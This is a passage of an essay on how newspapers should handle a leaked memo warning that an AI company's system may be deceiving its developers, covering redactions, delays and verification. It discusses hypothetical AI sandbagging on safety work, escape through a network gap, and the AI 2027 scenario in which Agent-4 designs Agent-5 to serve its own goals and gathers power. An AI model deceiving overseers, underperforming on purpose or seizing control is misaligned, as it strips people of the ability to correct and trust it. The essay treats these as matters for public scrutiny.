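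A request for time to fix the fault deserves the most care. If the system could escape through a known gap in the company's network, waiting several days for the company to close it is like holding a story until agents have left a country. But the company may want time to find out whether the system is deceiving anyone, and nobody can say when that work will end. The editor should ask what the company will do, by what date, and whether it will switch the system off in the meantime. The company weakens its argument that publication is too dangerous if it keeps using the system as before.

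The company might also offer to tell the public itself a little later, but that offer needs a date too. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents involving its AI agents, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). A company's public account may also be milder than its private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from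 its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Other requests would mainly protect the company from embarrassment. It might say the article would hurt its share price, upset customers or lead to hasty laws. Officials in *AI 2027* insist that there is an arms race and America has to be first. The harm they predict is voters and Congress acting on what they read. Gellman rejected much the same argument in 2013 about naming the PRISM companies.

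Good and bad reasons for redactions come mixed together. McCandlish gave two in a single sentence, and an editor could accept the concern about speeding up competitors while giving little weight to commercial sensitivity. But both might apply to the same paragraph of the memo, and only the company could explain how much a competitor could learn from it.

### What the article could leave out

If the memo contained roughly what the researchers in *AI 2027* found, an editor might divide its contents as shown in the table, which is based on what editors agreed to in earlier cases.

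| Part of the memo | What readers need | What to leave out | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' suspicion | That they think the system may be deceiving them, and how sure they are | Nothing | Warrantless wiretapping |
| The noise test | That the system seemed to be holding back on safety work | Settings, and the exact tasks affected | Nuclear sensors around Washington |
| The probes | That they raised alarms, and that they often raise false ones | Which internal signals they read, if secret | NSA codebreaking |
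| Weapons tests | How dangerous the evaluators judged the results | Questions, answers and materials | Flawed bomb designs for Iran |
| Design and training | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it | Bank records |
| Staff | Which executives decided to keep using the system | Names of the researchers | NSA employees in the Snowden files |
| Current use | Whether the system is still running, and on what | Details of any open security gap | CIA prisons |

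None of these omissions damages the warning, because it consists of who is worried, why, and what the company did about it. But an editor who cut the passage on false alarms to save space would distort the warning by removing the doubts about it. The New York Times made the same mistake with the Iranian missile cable when it left out the Russians' doubts.

The newspaper should probably not post the memo itself. Formatting, file data or an unusual phrase could identify the copy, and newspapers have several times failed to remove text they thought they had blacked out. But without the memo, readers could not check the article against it. Newspapers could copy a partial remedy from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. METR's November assessment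 says the opposite, and includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Newspapers usually say only that they have left something out, but they could also say whether the missing part would change a reader's view of the story.

### Why a hold of months would cost more

The New York Times held the wiretapping story for almost fourteen months. The NSA's program changed little in that time, so the harm from waiting grew fairly steadily. AI systems change much faster. KSL reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR warned that this could overstate the overall speed-up. By the end of a long hold, the memo might describe a system the company had already replaced with a more powerful one, perhaps built with the suspect system's help.

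The events in *AI 2027* move faster still. The leak happens in October 2027, and in the race ending, OpenBrain is by November using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve Agent-4's goals. A six-week hold, about as long as the group of news organisations kept the Glomar secret, would have ended too late to prevent that. A fourteen-month hold would have lasted until December 2028, by which time Agent-5 controlled all of the company's computing power. Real developments may well be slower.

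Suppose the chance of a serious accident starts at 0.1 per cent a month. If it stays there, the total chance over fourteen months is about 1.4 per cent. If it doubles every three months, the total is about 9 per cent, and most of that comes in the last few months. These figures are invented, and a company's safeguards might improve as fast as its systems.

Waiting does this much harm only if publication would reduce the danger. It might not, since in the scenario's race ending the committee hears the researchers' case and carries on. But the vote is close, and without the article the decision would have stayed with the company's leaders.

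### The case for checking first

A newspaper that publishes an unchecked memo could badly mislead its readers. METR's evaluators had weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and they still found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A reporter with a single document will not be better able to interpret it. An AI company could also say, perhaps truthfully, that its researchers write alarming memos all the time, much as officials told the Chicago Sun-Times that the nuclear plan for Haiphong was one contingency among many.

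Suppose that, before any test, an editor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is deceiving its developers. A test raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if it is and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. After one alarm, the chance rises to about 31 per cent, because 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31. After a second alarm from an unrelated test, it rises to 64 per cent, but if the two tests share a flaw, the second alarm adds much less. The editor should therefore ask an outside specialist whether the alarms are independent, describing the tests without handing over the memo.

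None of those figures would justify a headline saying the system is out of control. Even 31 per cent, however, would justify reporting that the company's own researchers fear this and that the company is still using the system. The editor has to establish whether the researchers wrote the memo, what their evidence is and how the company answered them, but does not have to settle whether they are right. The Times failed to keep this distinction in 1999, when it adopted the investigators' alarm about Wen Ho Lee as its own.

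False alarms also do lasting harm. Later in the race ending of *AI 2027*, people remember earlier predictions of AI disasters that never happened, and dismiss those who say that Agent-5 is gathering power. A mistaken article about a memo could likewise make readers dismiss a later, accurate one. It might also lead companies to share such memos with only a handful of people, or researchers to stop writing them. Diplomats similarly feared that their contacts would stop talking after the cables came out, and they were partly right, at least about vulnerable people.

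These are good reasons to spend several days, or even two or three weeks, confirming the memo and hearing the answers, but not to wait indefinitely, because the company could always run another test. An editor who agrees to wait should set a deadline at the start and keep reporting in the meantime, which the Times failed to do for most of 2005. If the company will not say whether the system is still running, the paper can report that refusal along with the warning.
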